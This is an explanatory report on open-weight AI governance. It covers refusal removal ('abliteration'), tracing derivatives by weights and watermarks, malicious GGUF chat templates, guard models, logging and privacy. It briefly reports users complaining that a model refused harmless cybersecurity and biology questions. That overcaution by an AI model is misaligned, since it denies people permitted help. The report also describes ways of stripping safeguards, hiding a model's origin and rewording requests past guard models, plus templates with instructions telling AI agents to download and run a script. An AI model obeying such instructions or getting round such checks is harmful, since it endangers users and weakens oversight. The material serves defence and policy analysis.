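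Hugging Face's own experience doesn't strongly support the need for altered models. After the July attack on its servers, it turned to the open-weight model GLM 5.2. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* doesn't describe that copy as altered, so the ordinary version seems to have been enough. SC Media, a trade publication, reports that some security companies find altered models valuable for red-teaming, or simulated attacks on their own systems, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

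A ban on public copies of altered models would have little effect on security companies, armies or skilled attackers, who can quickly alter a model privately. It would mainly affect people who can't or won't alter a model themselves, including casual users with bad intentions, curious hobbyists and researchers who study the altered models that other people download. Nobody has measured how large each of these groups is.

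A platform would also have to define what it bans. If it banned anything labelled "abliterated", uploaders would drop the label. If it banned any model that complies with dangerous requests, it would also ban base models and models that stopped refusing them after harmless fine-tuning. A rule against deliberately removing refusals comes closest to what supporters of a ban want, but the platform would have to work out what the uploader intended.

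Banned models may move to other sites. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from payment processors and gave uploaders a short time before removing them. Its users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If Hugging Face banned abliterated models, users could well respond in a similar way. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available if platforms take down such models, and some technology bloggers already urge people to save open models in case Hugging Face closes.

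But the Civitai case doesn't show that bans are useless, because the models moved to another large, convenient site that accepted them. If Hugging Face and its main competitors all had the same rule, copies would end up in places that are harder to find and less well protected against malware. That would deter some casual users, but it would also make it harder for researchers to see what is circulating.

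Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, suggests looking for a middle way between models that the developer fully controls and models with nearly every restriction removed, 何 reports. Better customisation options might meet some of the legitimate demand, such as for a model that discusses malware with a security team but still refuses to help with nerve agents. For models already online, the stronger case is for removing those marketed for attacks and requiring an identity check for access to any others that fail a test. A total ban would deprive honest users of more without clearly stopping many more attackers.

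### Tracing a copy through its weights

A platform can apply these rules to derivatives only if it knows which model a file came from, and uploaders don't always state this. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across borders, which makes it difficult to determine who is accountable for harm.

A platform can look for altered copies by comparing the weights of each new upload with those of well-known originals and checking for an unusually close match. This works better than comparing checksums, which are little help because changing a single weight changes the checksum. Fine-tuning and abliteration usually leave most weights close to their original values, while two models trained from different random starting weights end up with different values even if they learn from the same text.

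*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. The units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so someone can shuffle them, along with their connections, and the model will give the same answers. If two models have separate origins, a shuffled copy of the first should resemble the second about as closely as the unshuffled one does. If one descends from the other, shuffling destroys the resemblance. In a simple version of the test, the researcher makes *T* shuffled copies and calculates

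$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the real model}}{T + 1}$$

If none of 99 shuffled copies is as similar as the real model, *p* is 1/100. Two unrelated models would produce a *p* that low at most 1% of the time.

The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked after one of the models had been extensively fine-tuned. But a platform would need a much stricter threshold than 1%, because comparing three million unrelated uploads with a single original at that threshold would produce about 30,000 false matches.

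Someone could hide a model's origin from a simple comparison of weights by shuffling its units before uploading it. The researchers therefore designed a second test that matches the models' internal activity as they process text. It still works if someone has shuffled the units or changed the model's architecture. It can also show which parts of two models are related, which could help with a model merged from several others.

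A match shows that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. A copy of Llama fine-tuned to summarise medical notes would match the original just as an abliterated copy would, so the platform still has to test the model's behaviour to find out whether its refusals are intact. A distilled model that started from random weights would pass as independent, because the test detects only a shared starting point.

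### Watermarks built into the weights

Comparing weights requires the model files, which a hosting platform has but a paid chatbot's customer doesn't. A watermark could identify a model from its text alone. The usual kind is added while the model runs, by nudging its word choices into a pattern that a detector can recognise. Anyone who runs their own copy can switch this off, so researchers have looked for ways to build the watermark into the weights.

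Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, build on a method called GaussMark, which adds a small amount of random noise to some of a model's weights before release. The developer keeps a record of the noise as a secret key. To check a text *y*, the developer calculates

$$\psi = \frac{\langle \xi, \nabla_\theta \log p(y) \rangle}{\sigma \, \lVert \nabla_\theta \log p(y) \rVert}$$

Here ξ is the secret noise, σ is its strength, and *p*(*y*) is the probability the original model, without the noise, gives the text. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which moving the watermarked weights *θ* would make the text more likely. If the watermarked model wrote the text, that direction tends to line up with the noise and ψ is high. For unrelated text, ψ follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time. The developer can therefore set the false alarm rate in advance.

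Stronger noise is easier to detect but makes the model write worse. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem with further training that rewards the model for producing text with a strong watermark signal, while keeping it close to good human writing or to a better model. They report that the watermark becomes nearly as detectable as the strong ones hosted services can use, with similar text quality.

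Keeping the watermark in place when people alter the model is harder. *OpenMarkX* (2025) measured how often its own watermark and several older ones could still be detected after fine-tuning, with the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of texts without a watermark.

| Fine-tuning steps | New method | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70% | 48% |
| 1,500 | 37% | 23% |

If an investigator checked 1,000 texts, of which 100 came from the watermarked model after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, the better detector would flag 37 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. More than half of its alarms would therefore be false. The detector might still help show that a particular website runs a particular model, because the investigator could combine results from many texts from the same site.

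*OpenStamp* (2026) tested another new watermark on a version of Llama 2 for up to 2,500 training steps, or about 60 million tokens. It held up better than three earlier methods, but all four weakened. Training a model to follow instructions can also leave a watermark strong in general text but weaken it in the model's answers to instructions. This is a serious drawback for tracing chatbots, because most of what they write is such answers.

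*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) identifies three common modifications besides fine-tuning that threaten watermarks: storing the weights less precisely, setting some of them to zero, and merging the model with another. Merging has proved surprisingly damaging. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed specifically to survive merging, and tests it over several rounds with other fine-tuned models.

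Abliteration is not among those four kinds of modification. It changes a model less than long fine-tuning does, so a watermark might well survive it, but a developer would have to test this before relying on the watermark. The developer also has to add the watermark before publishing the weights.

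## Monitoring the places where open models run

Once a model is public, its developer and the platforms that distribute it can't see what people ask it. Whoever runs the model sometimes can, and what they see depends mainly on whose computer it runs on.

Many people use open models on someone else's computer. Any company with servers can offer a public model to customers, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out, and the hosts include Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Other companies run the models in their own products. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed using Chinese open-weight models,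 mainly to save money, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

| Where the model runs | Who can see the use | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A private computer | Only the user | The user can check the files and limit what the model may do; nobody else can act |
| A company's own servers | The company | Test the model, screen and log requests, restrict or close staff accounts |
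| A rented cloud machine | The customer sees everything; the provider sees who is paying and how hard the machine is working, but rarely the content | The provider can respond to complaints and suspend the customer |
| A hosted model service | The service sees every request and reply | Screen requests, limit or close accounts, report crimes |

A cloud provider would struggle to recognise misuse from the computing load alone. Fine-tuning a model on legal documents and fine-tuning it to stop refusing harmful requests can look much the same to the provider. Businesses also rent cloud machines on the understanding that the provider won't read what is on them.

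Some operators can read every request their service receives but don't want to stop misuse, because their business depends on it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of 212 cases involving services that used language models for crimes such as writing phishing emails and attack code. Some of these services ran on models with their safeguards removed.

A company can also lose control of its server by leaving it open to the internet without a password. Strangers can then use the model at the company's expense, and their requests will be mixed with those from its staff.

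### Checking the files

An organisation should check an open model's files before running it, because a download can contain more than weights. The popular GGUF format packages the weights with a chat template, a short script that turns the user's message into the text the model receives. The template applies to every request, but most users never look at it. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* calls it a "quiet, persistent policy layer" and counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

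The five infected "uncensored" models that the security research group Malspark found in November 2026 relied on these templates. In two of them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the uploader had hidden a Windows program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. An update then activated the program by changing the template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and start it.

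The Russian report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that chatting with the model did not infect the computer unless the user ran the command. Once running, the program could record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and steal passwords. The other three models were aimed at AI agents, which can act on a computer without a person typing each command. Their templates contained instructions for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The researcher could not establish what the script did.

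*免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) reports that people had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November, and 2,807 times when Hugging Face removed them two days later. Far fewer people may have been infected, since many would have ignored the command. The five repositories are also a tiny share of the millions Malspark scanned, although the scan could have missed tricks it wasn't designed to detect. "Uncensored" models make good bait because people can't get them from the original developer and have to trust a stranger's upload.

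Official-looking models can be dangerous too. In May, a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter copied the real model card almost word for word and contained password-stealing software. It had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers may have inflated that number to make the repository look trustworthy. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

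A company also cannot rely on the platform to catch everything. In November, the security firm JFrog found a fake Llama model that stole login details. Hours later, the same account uploaded a second model under a new name, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face did disable all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

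A careful company would follow the link on the developer's own website instead of searching for the model by name, then compare the checksums. Matching checksums show only that the company has the file the uploader published, so they don't help if the uploader is the attacker. If the model is a derivative of uncertain origin, the company can also compare the model's weights with those of the supposed original. It should read the template and settings files, and load the model for the first time on an isolated machine that holds no passwords. Because the November attack arrived in an update, the company should keep using the version it checked and inspect any new one before switching.

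Malspark has published a free tool that checks GGUF files for hidden programs and suspicious instructions. Switching to another format only partly solves the problem. 黃 cites a warning from Spectrum Security that the Safetensors format doesn't allow extra data at the end of a file, but models in that format still depend on separate settings files, which an attacker could alter.

### Testing the model again after every change

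Even fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals, so a company should run the same safety tests before and after each round of fine-tuning. Without the earlier results, it won't know whether a bad result is new.

Many organisations seem unsure how to monitor AI systems once they are in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, draws on the views of more than 200 workshop participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants asked whether organisations had recorded their systems' initial performance, and wanted agreed limits beyond which a change would trigger a review. They also complained that no trusted standards for monitoring exist. The report describes these problems but doesn't set rules for solving them.

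It divides monitoring into six kinds, according to what an organisation wants to know:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether the service is reliable
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with laws and policies
- what wider effects it has on people

A company that watches only for crashes and slow replies might not notice that its model no longer refuses any requests, because the model can still run normally.

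A company should test the whole system, including the tools and permissions the model will have at work, and test it again before adding more. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent. A customer-service model that can only write text might give a bad answer, but one that can issue refunds or run code could do damage directly. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face makes a similar argument about permissions and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach.

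### Screening requests with a guard model

A guard model can catch some of the requests that the main model should have refused. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a pair of guard models that anyone can download. An older kind of classifier learns what counts as unsafe from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules usually means retraining it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator instead writes a policy in plain language and supplies it with each message. The guard model checks whether the message breaks the policy and outputs its reasoning, which the operator can review.

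This suits open models because the businesses that run them need different rules. A hospital may want to allow detailed questions about overdoses that a homework site would block. If the policy blocks legitimate questions, staff can rewrite it the same day. But this kind of guard model is slower, and OpenAI recommends it where the quality of the judgement matters more than speed.

Two error rates matter when comparing guard models: how many dangerous requests they miss, and how many harmless ones they flag. As with data filtering, false alarms can swamp the real ones because dangerous requests are rare. If *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *d* the share of those that the guard model catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

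$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its guard model catches 90% of the dangerous requests but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The guard model would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Blocking every flagged request would block thousands of harmless ones.

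The service could send the flagged requests to a slower, more thorough guard model. If this second check confirmed 90% of the dangerous requests it received and cleared 95% of the harmless ones, 81 dangerous and about 500 harmless requests would remain flagged. Staff could review some of these, and about one in seven would be dangerous. However, 19 of the 100 dangerous requests would get through instead of 10.

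False alarms are especially hard to avoid in cybersecurity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of misuse detection for Google's hosted models, explains that harmful requests closely resemble valuable defensive ones and somewhat resemble ordinary programming. A guard model strict enough to stop most attackers may therefore also block many defenders.

Tse and colleagues think guard models are still useful for preventing accidental misuse and deterring unsophisticated users. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot for something dangerous out of curiosity will probably give up when the guard blocks the request. But someone who has the weights can run the model without the guard. They could also reword a request until it passes a public guard model, then try it on a service that uses the same guard.

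### Keeping logs and reporting incidents

A guard model that checks each message separately can miss patterns that show up in logs, such as one user rewording the same refused question 40 times. After an incident, logs also help a company work out what happened and whether its own fine-tuning caused it.

Rao and colleagues found several practical obstacles to monitoring. Records from a system spread over many machines are hard to piece together, monitoring everything can cost a lot, and staff may use AI services through personal accounts that their employer never sees. One workshop participant said that many organisations were not checking whether people used fine-tuned models to produce child sexual abuse material. This is one person's impression, taken from workshop notes, but it is a serious gap if true.

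Companies also don't always know where to send a report. Participants were unsure whether troubling behaviour by a model should be reported to the same place as an ordinary security flaw, and each public database of AI incidents has its own criteria. A company could settle some of this in advance by planning to report a fault in the original model to the developer, an infected copy to the hosting platform, and a serious crime to the police. The report should include the exact model version, any fine-tuning, and whether the guard model raised an alarm.

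The developer of an open model depends heavily on such reports, and the company should follow the developer's announcements of faults and corrected versions.

Privacy limits what a company can put in a report. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that the company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent it from sharing logs. But a developer can often reproduce the problem without the full conversation, using a description of the request and the failure with names and other identifying details removed.

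### A company that sells access to an altered model

A Palo Alto startup is named Abliteration, after the method of removing refusals. In September 2026 it launched a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company advertises it for offensive cybersecurity and other work that ordinary models refuse. A spokesperson said the company's models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

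If customers use the model on Abliteration's servers, the company can enforce those limits with a guard model, close accounts and keep records that the police could request. But Gizmodo doesn't report how the company enforces its limits or whether it verifies its customers' identities, so outsiders can't confirm that the limits are enforced.

Some critics object to the business itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, called it alarming that American companies sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, expects a grey market of companies offering models with their safeguards removed. But Abliteration's likely customers have a real complaint. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many users said it refused harmless questions on cybersecurity and biology.

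A hosted service is still a better place to apply rules than a public download, because a government can identify the company and require it to check its customers. Such rules matter most for the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a casual user who wants GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed may have to pay a host. A well-funded group could rent its own machines instead. Rules for hosted services would make much less difference for a small model that runs on a laptop.

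### What abuse of closed models can reveal

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers of open models use indirect evidence where they can't observe misuse themselves. Developers can study abuse of comparable closed models, monitor the derivatives that people publish, and share warnings with other companies.

Anthropic can observe how people use Claude. Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* describes a report the company published in September 2026 on attempts to misuse the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* covers a case disclosed that month, in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. Others will probably attempt the same tasks with open models of similar ability, so the developers of those models can add the tasks to their worst-case evaluations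 before the next release.

This evidence shows what kinds of misuse to expect but is a poor guide to how common they are. Someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, and people Anthropic bans may switch to a local model. Abuse of closed models could therefore fall while abuse of open ones rises.

Companies may be unwilling to share warnings. Rao and colleagues say that companies have little incentive to report incidents and treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. Research on open models can be more public. Base Labs, the research group of the hosting company Baseten, promises in *A note from the lab* to publish all of its work. That would make any monitoring methods it developed available to other hosts, including Baseten's competitors.

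### Monitoring and privacy

黃 writes that people run models on their own computers both for privacy and to escape restrictions, and that outsiders can't tell which reason applies. The privacy concern is reasonable. Straight Arrow News reports that South Korea's government temporarily removed the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from national app stores over allegations that its maker had sent users' data to China without consent. People who run DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own machines don't send the company any prompts.

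Hosted services also compete on privacy. Baseten offers GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 to business customers through Microsoft's cloud and says it stores no prompts or responses. A service with that policy can still run a guard model on each request as it arrives, but it can't search old conversations for a pattern or reconstruct what a customer did before an attack. Under Baseten's offer, customers' administrators can also block particular models.

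A service could also discard ordinary conversations quickly and keep only those the guard model flags. In the invented example above, the two-stage check would keep fewer than 600 of a million daily requests. Most of those would still belong to innocent people, so the service would need to limit access to them and delete them after a fixed time. Another option is to study usage in aggregate. Rao and colleagues cite Clio, an Anthropic tool that looks for patterns in how people use its models, and describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A summary might show that requests about malware had doubled without identifying who sent them.

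The case for monitoring is strongest when a service offers a powerful model to strangers. Misuse of such a service could do a lot of harm, and its customers already accept that their requests pass through someone else's computer. A hospital that runs a model for its own doctors also needs logs, mainly to protect patients, but has little reason to let an outside company read them.

Extending this monitoring to private computers would be much harder to justify. A government would have to require monitoring software on them, and anyone able to remove a model's refusals could probably remove that software too. Honest users would then lose their privacy without the software catching the people it was meant to catch.
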